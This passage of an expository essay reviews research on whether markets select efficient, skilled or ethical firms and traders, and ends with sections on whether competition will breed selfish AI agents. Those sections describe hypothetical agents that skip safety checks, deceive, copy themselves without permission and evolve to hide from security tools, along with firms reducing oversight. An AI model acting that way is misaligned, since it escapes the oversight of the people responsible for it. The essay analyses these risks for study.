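Job growth may be the wrong measure, because a firm that automates well can sell more with fewer workers. Dosi and colleagues therefore also tested how well productivity predicts sales growth. A firm's productivity in the current and previous years, together with its average over the period, accounted for 14–19% of the variation in sales growth in the median sector, depending on the country. In *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues had found only 3–5% for French and Italian firms, but their method left out the previous year's productivity and any lasting differences between firms.

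Even the higher figure overstates the case for selection. Dosi and colleagues find that changes in productivity account for nearly all of the 14–19%, and the level of productivity for almost none. In the median sector, a firm that is 1% more productive this year has sales growth about 0.2 percentage points higher, but a firm that was 1% more productive last year has sales growth about 0.2 points lower. So a firm that becomes 10% more productive sells about 2% more that year. If it then keeps its advantage, the two effects cancel, and from the next year on it grows no faster than its competitors.

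Under the share rule, a firm with a lasting advantage would keep gaining market share. Here, a firm with half the market that becomes 10% more productive grows to about 50.5% of it and then stops gaining share.

Higher profits don't seem to lead reliably to growth. Bottazzi and colleagues found that more efficient firms earn persistently higher profits, but that both productivity and profitability predict growth poorly. Owners may take the profit out instead of reinvesting it, as Dutta and Radner's profit maximizers do, or they may not want to run a larger company. Firms may also struggle to win new customers, as the new plants in Foster and colleagues' study did. These studies don't establish which explanation matters most.

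The evidence has two weaknesses, one that could overstate selection and one that could understate it. A rush of new orders can raise a firm's sales and its output per worker in the same year, before it hires more workers, and this would look like a reward for efficiency. Dosi and colleagues expect errors of this sort to make selection look stronger than it is. They also couldn't tell whether a firm that disappeared from their data had closed or had merely stopped reporting, so they left out exit, and most selection might happen through exit. Studies that include entry and exit disagree about how much these add to productivity growth. Some found small effects in the United States and Israel, and another found a larger one in Canada.

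The data also cover only eight years, and an advantage too small to detect in that time could still determine which firms exist after a century. But few industries keep the same products and technology that long, so such slow selection would rarely finish.

Business growth in the United States has also become less responsive to productivity. Ryan Decker and three colleagues found in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) that a given change in productivity now leads a business to add or cut fewer jobs than it did in earlier decades. The productivity changes had become larger, so a lack of differences between firms can't explain the weaker response. Filippo Biondi and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakening after 2000 in data from 19 European countries, although productivity changes there had become smaller as well.

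Firms mostly improve by changing what they do. Alchian allowed for this when he added imitation and experiment back into his argument. This process differs from the one Friedman relied on, because a firm can copy a better method without first losing its capital.

### Day traders in Taiwan

Selection ought to be faster among traders than among firms, since a bad trade reduces a trader's capital at once. *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) tests whether day traders' skill lasts, using a record of every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006 that identifies each trader. Day traders, who buy and sell the same share on the same day, are almost certainly trying to predict prices, and because they trade so often, their skill is easier to tell from luck.

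In an average year, about 450,000 individuals did some day trading. Among the 277,000 who traded more than about $20,000 worth of shares this way, roughly 20% made money after commissions and taxes.

Many of those winners were lucky. Barber and colleagues calculated that 3.9% of day traders would make money in two consecutive years by chance alone. The actual figure was 6.6%, so some traders had skill, but about two-thirds of one year's winners failed to make money the next.

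Barber and colleagues looked for skilled traders by ranking traders on one year's results and measuring their returns the following year. They did the same with traders ranked by how much they had traded. The table shows average returns per day of trading, adjusted for overall market movements.

| Group, based on the previous year | Before costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 best performers | +0.613% | +0.379% |
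| 500 largest day traders | +0.144% | −0.074% |
| Traders ranked below the top 10,000 | −0.115% | −0.289% |

Only about the top 4,000 day traders, less than 1% of the total, went on to make reliable profits. That estimate assumes everyone paid the lowest commissions available. At the highest legal commission, the number falls to about 1,000.

The best traders earned more in small and volatile shares, and slightly more around earnings announcements. They also tended to concentrate on a few companies. These patterns suggest that they knew something about those companies or reacted faster to news. If so, their trades probably helped move prices toward the right level, as Cootner had argued.

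Differences of this size would be decisive if nothing else affected traders' wealth. If a trader from the best group and one from the worst each staked all their wealth once per trading day and reinvested whatever was left, the better trader's relative wealth would double about every 104 trading days. A change of that size took more than a century for the investor who slightly overestimated long-run growth.

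Yet the population of day traders hardly improved. Day trading stayed fairly stable at about 17% of all trading on the exchange, although most day traders lost money. In *Learning, Fast or Slow*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that among these traders, those who lose are more likely to quit than those who profit, as the hypothesis predicts. But day traders as a group still lost money, and traders with a history of losses accounted for 74% of day-trading volume.

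Newcomers replace day traders who quit, much as they do in Bouchaud and Farmer's model. Day traders can also have other income. In the standard models, a trader who loses all her wealth cannot bet again, but a dentist who loses his savings on shares can start again with next month's earnings. He can stay in the market even if he loses money as fast as he puts it in.

Much of the money that bad traders lose goes to brokers and the government rather than to good traders. The lowest group in the table lost 0.115% a day before costs and 0.289% after them, so brokers' fees and Taiwan's tax on share sales made up about 60% of its losses. The largest day traders had modest skill, but they also lost money after costs.

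The best traders may be unable to expand very far, because someone who does especially well in small companies' shares can buy only so many before pushing up the price. Barber and colleagues measured returns on trades, not each person's total wealth, so we can't tell from their results whether skilled traders came to own more of the market. Day traders also don't represent investors in general, many of whom hold the same shares for years and get far less feedback on whether their beliefs are right.

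### A laboratory test of biased beliefs

Researchers can rarely tell from field data what traders believe or how much of their wealth they spend, and the theory depends on both. Ben, for example, drove out Ana despite his wrong beliefs because he saved a larger share of his wealth. Accurate traders could also lose in real markets if people with wrong beliefs generally save and invest more.

Kendall and Oprea (2018) tested this in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?* Participants divided their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on a hard puzzle based on the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version of that problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. A player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the others to show it is empty. The closed door that the player didn't pick now has a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize, but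 most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide it.

The formulas from the betting model give a rough estimate of how much this mistake could cost. Suppose two traders save at the same rate and bet on the two closed doors in proportion to their beliefs. One stakes half her money on each door, while the other correctly stakes two-thirds of hers on the door the player didn't pick. The first trader's wealth relative to the second's would halve about every 12 rounds. She could make up for her error by saving about 6% more than the second trader each round.

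Kendall and Oprea found the opposite pattern. Most participants in the main version of the experiment had severely biased beliefs, and these participants consumed too much. The minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the best amount. Bad forecasters therefore fell behind through both their bets and their spending. This is good evidence for the hypothesis in the case that worried theorists most, though it comes from one kind of problem. People can also save too much, as they did in Oprea's earlier experiment.

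Markets might also filter out mistakes before anyone loses money, if people who are likely to be wrong choose not to bet. In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea ran betting markets, auctions and committees using 15 well-known reasoning problems. When participants could decide how much to participate, some errors shrank a great deal in the group's result, while others didn't shrink at all. Much of the difference depended on whether people could judge their own performance. On some problems, those who got the answer right were also much more confident, so the others left the betting to them. When people who are wrong are just as confident, they bet too, and their opinions count for less only after they have lost money.

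## Can a firm or investor that gives up profit for others survive?

A trader who makes no mistakes can still fall behind by giving money away. In the betting model, giving has the same effect on her future wealth as a lower savings rate, because she can't reinvest a dollar she donates, just as she can't reinvest one she spends on dinner.

### What giving costs

Suppose two traders have the same beliefs and reinvest everything, except that one gives away 1% of her wealth each period. The rule for the ratio of two traders' wealth implies that the ratio of her wealth to his falls by 1% each period, so it halves about every 69 periods. If they start with equal wealth, her share of their combined wealth falls to 27% after 100 periods and below 1% after about 460.

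Better forecasting can make up for the wealth lost by giving. Suppose the true chance of a wet season is 60% and the giver knows it. A rival who puts the chance at 53% gives nothing away, but he loses relative wealth on his bets as fast as she does through her gifts. The table shows the same comparison for other levels of giving. These figures come from applying the earlier formulas to gifts, not from a published study.

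| Wealth given away each period | Periods until the giver's relative wealth halves | Rival's belief that would cancel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 58% |
| 1% | 69 | 53% |
| 2% | 34 | 50% |
| 5% | 14 | 44% |

This protection lasts only while every rival who gives less also forecasts worse. Ana could give away 2% of her wealth each season and keep pace with Ben, who believes the chance is 50%. But a third trader who knew what Ana knows and gave nothing away would outgrow them both.

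An investor can also offset her giving by spending less on herself. If she spends 3% of her wealth on herself and gives away 1%, she reinvests 96%, the same as a trader who spends 4% on himself and gives nothing away. If both earn the same return, their wealth grows at the same rate.

Giving away a share of its capital each year slows a firm's growth far more than giving away the same share of its profit. A firm that earns 5% a year on its capital and gives away 1% of that capital gives up about a fifth of its profit. If it instead gives away 1% of its profit and reinvests the rest, it grows at 4.95% a year instead of 5%, and its capital would take about 1,450 years to fall to half that of an otherwise equal rival.

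### Employers who pay to discriminate

Racial discrimination was the first case economists used to work out what happens to people who give up profit to satisfy a preference. Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) described racial prejudice as a taste that employers pay to indulge. If black and white workers do a job equally well, but prejudice has pushed black workers' wages down to $18 an hour while white workers earn $20, an employer who hires only white workers pays $2 an hour more for the same work than an unprejudiced competitor who hires black workers. Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that in the long run "only the least discriminatory firms survive."

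Competition may close the pay gap between black and white workers without driving out every prejudiced employer. As unprejudiced firms expand, they hire more black workers and bid up their wages. Once wages are equal, an employer can hire only white workers at no extra cost.

*Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager, 2016) tests Arrow's prediction with a 2004 experiment. Teams of three young men, one black, one white and one Latino, applied in person for jobs at 170 New York businesses, using fictitious résumés with the same education and experience. White applicants got a callback or job offer 31% of the time, Latino applicants 25% and black applicants 15%.

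Devah Pager later traced 139 of these employers in a business database. By 2010, after the financial crisis, 36% of the 33 employers that had discriminated against the black applicant had gone out of business, compared with 17% of the other 106. Differences in size, sales and industry explained little of the gap.

Those percentages amount to about 12 closures in one group and 18 in the other, so the estimate is rough. Pager also points out that bad management, rather than prejudice, may have closed these businesses. Employers often say they hire on a "gut feeling," and someone who hires that way may invest that way too. Discrimination would then be a sign of bad management, which could make a firm fail even if the discrimination itself cost very little.

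*Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2009) found a similar pattern for women in start-ups. Firms that began with very few female employees for their industry closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share. Firms with unusually many women lasted as long as typical ones. The most male-dominated firms that survived hired more women over time, so some of the change came from employers altering their behavior, as in the productivity data.

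Evidence on growth is weaker. Pager describes a 2002 study by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske, which found that US manufacturing plants with more women were more profitable, especially where plants had market power. This fits Becker's theory, because employers who avoided hiring women were passing up cheaper labor. But over five years, plants with more women didn't grow faster, and plants with fewer women weren't more likely to change owners. More productive firms often fail to expand for long, and the same seems true of firms that profit from hiring fairly.

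Becker's argument applies whether the employer's taste is good or bad. An employer who pays $2 an hour above the going wage out of sympathy for his workers has the same extra costs as one who pays it out of prejudice. If the higher wage doesn't make anyone work harder or stay longer, both are at the same disadvantage against their competitors.

Becker also argued that if customers are prejudiced, employers who care only about profit will cater to them. An employer who refuses to discriminate then loses business. So competition favors what customers will pay for over what owners want for its own sake, whether or not either is good.

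### Does competition make firms less ethical?

William Baumol applied this reasoning to good conduct in a 1991 book, *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue*. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (Ponthière and Stevens, 2024) quotes his conclusion that perfect markets "impose vice rather than virtue." Suppose a farm can produce a dozen eggs for $2, including a normal return on capital, and giving the hens decent space costs another $1. If anyone can enter the market and customers care only about price, the price falls to $2. A farm that spends the extra dollar must either sell at a loss or charge $3 and sell nothing. Baumol concluded that firms can afford good works only if they have market power or if such works also raise profit, for instance by attracting customers or staff.

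*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) describes how a firm's ethical standards can slip long before the firm is in danger of closing. In its account, owners value ethical conduct but give up less profit for it when they are poorer. When one firm cuts its costs by hiring children, prices fall. Other owners then earn less, so they are less willing to pay for adult workers, and some start hiring children too, even though they are no greedier than before.

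Bribery illustrates how competition among firms spreads conduct that lowers costs. An importer who bribes a customs officer to charge less than the official tariff can undercut honest importers, and neither he nor the officer has any reason to report the other. If the officer instead demands a bribe on top of the full tariff, the importer's costs rise and he has a reason to complain. Shleifer expects competition among firms to spread only the first kind of bribery. Competition for government jobs can spread both, because the officials who collect the most in bribes can pay the most for their posts.

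In the main model of *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023), each firm chooses a price and an ethical standard, and its owner cares about both money and the good or harm that each unit of its product does. Under certain conditions, more competition doesn't change the standard.

The egg farm shows why. Suppose its owner values better lives for the hens at $1.50 per dozen eggs sold. The space costs him $1 per dozen, so he provides it. If the price of eggs falls from $5 to $3.50, he earns much less, but the space still costs $1 and is still worth $1.50 to him, so he makes the same choice.

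Competition makes cutting corners more tempting, because a firm that charges a little less can take many customers from its rivals. But competition also reduces the profit on each of those customers. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the two effects cancel exactly if prices can adjust, the cost of ethical conduct rises in proportion to output, and people judge good and harm by the amount done.

The two owners behave differently because Shleifer's cares less about ethics as he gets poorer, while Dewatripont and Tirole's puts the same dollar value on the hens' comfort however little he earns. The more realistic assumption probably depends on how much the owner stands to lose. A wealthy owner may hardly notice losing a tenth of his profit, but someone about to lose his house probably values the hens' comfort less than he used to.

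In both accounts, the humane farm loses money on every dozen once the price falls below $3. Its owner might still think the hens are worth the loss, but he has to pay for feed. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore add the condition that every firm must cover its costs. Under that condition, fierce competition pulls every firm toward the standard of the least ethical owner when customers benefit from bad conduct. Ponthière and Stevens find that an owner's ethics can also stop mattering when customers prefer good conduct, and that firms then provide only as much of it as customers demand.

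Even under strong competition, a firm can act for the benefit of others if its customers, workers and investors cover the cost. Suppose treating hens humanely adds a dollar to the cost of a dozen eggs. If buyers will pay 50 cents more, farm workers will accept 30 cents less, and investors will give up 20 cents, the owner can treat the hens well without losing money, even if he doesn't care about them. But if the others cover only 80 cents and the owner pays the remaining 20, a less scrupulous competitor can undercut him.

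### When prices are fixed or customers can't see

The cancellation also fails when prices are fixed. Suppose the government sets a doctor's fee at $50 and each visit costs her $20. She makes $30 per visit, however many other doctors there are. If patients want false sick notes and can easily switch doctors, she loses a lot of money by refusing to write them. If competition could push the fee down toward $20, she would lose much less by refusing. With fixed prices, more competition therefore pushes conduct toward what customers want, whether good or bad.

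Two experiments that Dewatripont and Tirole discuss fit this account. In a study by Björn Bartling and colleagues (2015), sellers set their own prices and chose between a clean product and a cheaper one that harmed a third party. More competition didn't reduce their concern for the third party. Armin Falk and colleagues (2020) gave people a fixed €10 that they could keep or give up to save a mouse's life. Many more people kept the money when the mouse would survive only if all eight members of a group gave it up than when one person decided alone. They had no price to adjust, and each could reasonably think that the mouse would die anyway. Because the second experiment had no market, it shows only how people may excuse themselves when others are likely to do the same harm.

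Customers also have to know which firms behave well. In *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026), they can see only the average conduct of an industry. Suppose that humane treatment adds $1 to the cost of a dozen eggs, and that buyers would pay $1.50 more if every farm were humane. A farm with no competitors would spend the $1 and collect the whole $1.50. If only one of ten farms becomes humane, the average improves by a tenth, so all ten farms collect an extra 15 cents, including the nine that spent nothing. More competitors therefore mean worse conduct here, even though customers care and prices are flexible. A label that buyers trust would solve the problem because each farm would be rewarded for its own conduct.

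*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) suggests that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response, or if firms respond to new competitors by specializing in a niche.

### How firms that give something up can last

A firm gives up no profit if its customers pay the full cost of its good conduct. *Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) shows that ethical brands can survive this way even with free entry and zero profit. Some firms contribute to a good cause and add exactly the amount of the contribution to the price, which customers who care about the cause pay. Other firms sell the ordinary product at cost to everyone else. All the firms maximize profit, so none can undercut the others by being less generous.

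However, the contribution is smaller than the caring customers would like. Each buyer weighs the higher price against what her own contribution is worth to her, and ignores its value to everyone else who cares about the cause. If all the ethical brands raised their contributions somewhat, every caring customer could be better off. But a firm that then contributed slightly less and charged a lower price would take the other brands' customers.

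Consumers also buy ethically less often than they intend to. Besley and Ghatak cite British figures from 2005 in which 83% of consumers intended to act ethically on a regular basis, but only around 5% consistently bought that way. A firm that set its prices based on what people tell pollsters would lose most of its customers.

Owners can fund ethical spending by taking less income. Suppose an ordinary firm earns 10% on its capital, pays half of that to its owner and reinvests the rest. An ethical rival earns only 8%, but its owner takes out 3%. Both firms grow at 5%, so the ethical firm can keep up as long as its owner accepts the smaller income. It becomes vulnerable when that owner dies or sells, because a new owner who doesn't share her values can stop the ethical spending and keep the money. Dewatripont and Tirole suggest that the choice of legal form can help. A benefit corporation,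 for example, has a charter that protects managers who put a stated social purpose ahead of profit.

Outside investors need not share the owner's values if the business is productive enough to pay them the going return. The unusually productive firms in Dutta and Radner's model could pay that return and put the surplus into a reserve. An owner could instead spend the surplus on the hens, for as long as competitors can't copy the firm.

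Market power also lets firms give up some profit and survive. Shleifer notes that protesters can persuade Nike not to use child labor because its brand earns it more than a normal profit, whereas a subcontractor without that extra profit may have to hire children or close. Firms can also give up some profit where selection is weak. In US manufacturing, for example, much less productive firms stay open, so a well-run firm could spend 1% or 2% of its revenue on other people and still have lower costs than many of its competitors.

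But weaker competition would give more freedom to bigoted owners as well as generous ones. Hellerstein and her colleagues found the strongest sign of costly discrimination against women in plants with market power, which could best afford it.

Laws remove the disadvantage by making every competitor bear the same cost. If all farms must give their hens more space, the price of eggs settles at $3, and cruel farms can no longer undercut humane ones. Competition then helps to keep the cost of humane eggs low. But the law must apply to everyone who sells in the market. If foreign farms can still sell eggs for $2, humane farms at home will close and production will move abroad. Shleifer doubts that governments can easily resist competitive pressure to cut costs, especially where enforcement is weak. A farmer who bribes the inspector to ignore violations again has lower costs than farmers who obey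 the law.

Shleifer is more hopeful about the long run. Competition makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, both as customers and through their governments. Fewer owners may therefore have to choose between hiring children and losing business in the future, because customers will pay for decent conduct or the law will require it. This doesn't help the subcontractor who refuses to hire children today.

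### When others can see what a firm cares about

A preference that loses money directly can also earn it back by changing how other people behave. Suppose a customer must pay in advance for a machine. The supplier makes $20 by delivering what he promised and $60 by delivering junk, so a supplier who can't bring himself to cheat gives up $40 on every order. The cheat does better if customers can't tell who would cheat, but if they can, they order only from the honest supplier and the cheat makes nothing.

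Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved a much more general result in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007). They considered people who care about something besides their own payoff, such as fairness, revenge or another person's welfare. In almost every strategic situation, and for almost every family of such tastes, having some degree of the taste raises a person's actual payoff, because others see it and respond. A process that favors people with higher payoffs therefore won't produce a population of people who care only about their own payoffs. This can hold even when others see the taste imperfectly.

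Under the theorem, a taste that raises profit can be aggressive as well as kind. In the earlier example of two firms selling the same product, a manager who is visibly determined to overproduce makes the other firm cut its output, and so earns more than a profit maximizer would.

When firms compete by setting prices, an owner known to dislike price wars can earn more than she would by maximizing profit. Suppose two shops have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 12 minus its own price plus 0.8 times the other shop's price. If both maximize profit, each charges $10 and earns $100. Suppose instead that one owner is known to hate price wars and always charges $12. The other shop does best by raising its price to $10.80. The owner who charges $12 then earns about $104, and her rival about $117.

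She earns more than she would as a profit maximizer, but less than her rival across the street. As with the aggressive firm, whether her concern for her rival spreads depends on whether she competes for capital with shops in many towns or only with that rival. Customers pay more at both shops because she competes less aggressively.

### Nonprofits and worker cooperatives

A nonprofit can earn a surplus but can't legally distribute it to owners. This restriction may make it harder to raise money, but it also prevents anyone from withdrawing capital when a better investment appears elsewhere.

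In a 2003 study of US hospitals, Henry Hansmann, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that where demand for hospital care fell, for-profit hospitals reduced their capacity most readily and nonprofit hospitals without a religious affiliation least readily. Nonprofits can therefore outlast for-profit competitors in a declining market, but this doesn't show that they are more efficient or treat patients better.

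A nonprofit may also survive by becoming more like its competitors. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study by Richard Arnould and colleagues, which found that nonprofit hospitals tied managers' pay and job security more closely to financial results when they faced more competition from for-profit hospitals. Donors responded by giving less. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, if customers benefit from bad conduct and competition is intense, the entry of a single for-profit firm is enough to make all the nonprofits in a market lower their standards to match it.

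Patients' outcomes can depend heavily on who owns the provider. A 2021 study by Atul Gupta and colleagues estimated that when private equity firms owned US nursing homes, short-term deaths among Medicare patients were 10% higher and taxpayers' spending per stay was 11% higher. The homes cut nursing staff and spent more on fees, interest and rent. Patients and their families can't easily judge the quality of care in advance, so a home that keeps more nurses may not attract enough extra residents to cover the added cost.

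Worker cooperatives, which their employees own and control, survive well. In *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?* (2014), Gabriel Burdín compared them with conventional firms in Uruguay from 1997 to 2009. After he left out the smallest firms and adjusted for differences in taxes, the cooperatives' risk of closing was about 30% lower than that of conventional firms.

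One likely reason worker cooperatives survive is that their members will take a pay cut to keep their jobs. Ben Craig and John Pencavel found in 1992 that when business was bad, plywood cooperatives in the Pacific Northwest mostly cut pay, while conventional mills cut jobs. The members accepted a lower return as both owners and workers, so the cooperative could survive a plywood price that would have closed a competitor.

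Cooperatives still employ few people in most countries. If they fail no more often than other firms, this must be mostly because people seldom start them and they expand little. Workers rarely have much capital to start a business, and outside investors are reluctant to put money into a firm they can't control.

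## Are AI agents selected by markets as firms and traders are?

Worker cooperatives expand slowly, partly because investors are wary of a business they can't control. An AI agent's owner, by contrast, has nearly complete control over it and can copy it, rewrite its instructions or delete it. In most of the economic models, a firm or trader that earns more and reinvests the earnings also grows. An AI agent can earn more without being run in more copies, because one person may keep the money while someone else decides how many to run.

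An AI agent can spread as a product or as an investor. It spreads as a product when buyers order more of its work and developers run more copies of it, and as an investor when it controls money, earns a return and reinvests it. A coding agent that nobody wants will disappear even if it has no money of its own to lose, while a trading agent with a growing account can expand without customers.

Suppose two agents review contracts equally well for $10 each, but one also spends $1 of computing time per contract on free advice for tenants who can't pay. If the agents compete as products, the generous one loses business only when somebody acts on the difference in cost. Its developer might see the lower profit and retire the design, or the rival might cut its price by $1 and attract buyers. If each agent instead pays for its own growth, the generous one grows more slowly even if nobody notices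 the difference, because it has $1 less to reinvest after every contract.

### What agents earn and own today

For now, AI agents compete mostly as products. The law generally treats software as property, so whatever an agent earns belongs to the person or company that runs it. Trading programs already manage investors' money, but people decide how much to leave with them.

Agents spend money whenever they work. A language model produces text in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, point out that most real-world systems either charge for tokens or limit them. An agent that thinks for longer uses more tokens and therefore costs its owner more.

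To save and reinvest, an agent also has to last. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes Eric Drexler's observation that developers increasingly combine many specialized models in one system. The system may start dozens of them for brief tasks, with no lasting entity in charge, so nothing in it could accumulate wealth over the years. Other systems do last. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* describes platforms such as OpenClaw, which give a language model a permanent memory, access to tools, and a control loop that decides when it acts. An owner could give such an agent a budget and let it reinvest what it earns.

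Even then, the owner would set the agent's savings rate by deciding how much to withdraw. A less capable agent could therefore outgrow a better one if its owner withdrew less, as a worse firm with a more patient owner can in Blume and Easley's model.

### Copies, newcomers and learning

The table compares AI agents with firms and traders on the points that decide who survives in the economic models.

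| | Firms | Traders | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Rivals imitate routines imperfectly | Skill is hard to pass on | Anyone who has the software can copy it exactly |
| Entry | New plants take years to win customers | Anyone with savings can start | A new agent takes minutes, a new leading model far longer |
| Who keeps the earnings | The firm, after payouts | The trader | The owner, unless the owner lets the agent reinvest |
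| Who decides what grows | Owners, investors and customers | Nobody, since wealth compounds by itself | Developers and buyers, unless agents pay for their own copies |
| How behavior changes | Mostly through improvement within firms | Traders learn or quit | Developers update every copy at once, and some agents learn as they work |

Exact copying of AI agents removes a limit on the growth of good firms that protects weak ones. Well-run textile firms in India stayed small, apparently because their managers had no time to run anything larger. A developer with one good agent and enough computers can run a thousand equally skilled copies. If buyers liked a new design so much that its number of copies rose by 10% a week relative to all the others, it would go from 1% of the market to half in about 48 weeks. Better firms in French manufacturing gain jobs so slowly that even a smaller shift would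 take decades.

Selection also cannot act on perfect copies, because they do not differ. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), note that evolution needs copying that is accurate but not flawless, and that it is unclear where new variants of AI will come from. Copying errors could produce a few, but developers or other AI systems will probably create most of them on purpose.

New agents can attract attention quickly. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, OpenClaw collected 100,000 stars within weeks of its launch in late 2025 and had 240,000 by early 2026. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest, not paying customers. Training a leading model is still slow and expensive, but anyone can turn an existing model into a new agent by writing instructions for it.

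Such easy entry could reduce the surplus that lets some firms be generous. Dutta and Radner's most productive firms keep their surplus because rivals can't copy them instantly. Software is easier to copy than a factory, at least when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer who keeps the weights secret can still earn a surplus and choose how to use it. If the developer publishes them, the design may spread to millions of computers, most of which earn the developer nothing, so a design can take over a market even if its developer goes bankrupt.

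It is harder to tell what the market is selecting when agents learn, because selection requires stable rules and these agents may not keep theirs. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of recent research, describes agents that keep updating themselves from experience and failure without human help, sometimes against opponents that are also adapting. If agents change faster than buyers can compare them, last month's profits are weak evidence of which agent is better now.

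Developers can also change every copy of an agent overnight. If a company replaces the model behind its million agents with a better one, an economist who tracks companies would record an improvement within the firm, while one who tracks models would record a new model displacing an old one. Both would be right, even if the company's market share didn't change.

AI agents can pass on what they learn by copying, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out, whereas animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes. Suppose one agent out of a thousand discovers that skipping a safety check cuts its costs by a fifth. Its owner could copy its notes to the other 999 that evening, perhaps without reading them. Learning and selection would then work together, with the agent finding the shortcut and the owner spreading it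 for profit.

### Will competition make AI selfish?

Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their traits, and some traits must lead to more surviving copies than others. Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three, because there will be many different agents, developers will base new ones on old ones that did well, and companies will drop the rest. Software can also go through many generations in the time an animal takes to go through one.

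He then argues that the winners will tend to be selfish, meaning they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some profitable illegal ones. Competition also pushes companies to supervise less. A company that has checked an agent's advertisements for a year without having to correct one will be tempted to stop paying for the checks. Hendrycks thinks careful developers can't prevent this by building kind agents, because agents from less careful developers would outcompete them.

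Hendrycks applies this broad definition of selfishness even to an AI that automates a task and leaves a worker without a job. By that standard, an agent that reads X-rays more cheaply than a radiologist may count as selfish, although the hospital gets what it paid for. Most people would accept that cheap and useful agents will spread, but they disagree about whether competition will also produce agents that deceive people and seek power.

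Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ, puppies inherit their parents' traits, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Many breeds still became meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

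The key issue for Boudry and Friederich is who controls AI reproduction. People decided to build GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models and copying itself with slight changes. While people make such decisions, they can discard systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, they would "go feral," like domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous. They also warn that a domesticated AI need not be safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army might breed lethal AI.

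They also consider whether competition could lead developers to breed dangerous AI against their own wishes. Commercial aviation became much safer while airlines competed for customers, and nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's poor security, and the resulting legal settlements helped bankrupt it. AI has a wider range of uses than an airplane, and its developers understand it less well. But breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding heredity, though they occasionally produced a poisonous variety of potato.

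Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that customers, regulators and courts made safety profitable in these examples. Airline passengers have an unusually strong reason to care about safety because their own lives are at risk, whereas an AI agent may harm someone other than its buyer.

Controlling how animals are bred also doesn't let a breeder control the market. The humane egg farmer in the earlier example decides everything about his hens, but he still goes out of business if customers care only about price. A developer can likewise build exactly the agent she wants and find that nobody buys it.

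Boudry and Friederich therefore have a good answer to the fear that markets will breed AI with an instinct for domination. Their argument gives much less reason to expect that agents that help people for free will survive market selection. A company that selects agents for profit will keep the contract reviewer that skips the advice to tenants, and that agent may be docile.

Docility can also cause harm. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that people select AI for usefulness, and argues that this selection makes AI submissive and eager to please. It warns about chatbots that agree with users who have unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions. Some of those users have become paranoid or psychotic, and some have killed themselves.

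### How long can people stay in control of the breeding?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), make nearly the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They report that in ecosystems even very simple digital organisms reliably evolve to cheat, deceive and live off one another.

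They are less confident in selective breeding, however. Farmers have bred cows for milk and corn for large cobs, traits that don't help them escape, but developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. Imperfect control can also make matters worse, as when antibiotics kill all but the resistant bacteria. Suppose a million programs are copying themselves without permission, and a new security tool deletes all but the 100 that happen to be able to hide from it. If those 100 keep copying themselves, there could soon be a million again, all able to hide from the tool.

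Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that intelligence doesn't come with a desire to escape. People have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and they now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with an email account and a budget can do far more damage in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

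The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version is better. Müller and colleagues think such methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people are still the breeders because they chose the tests.

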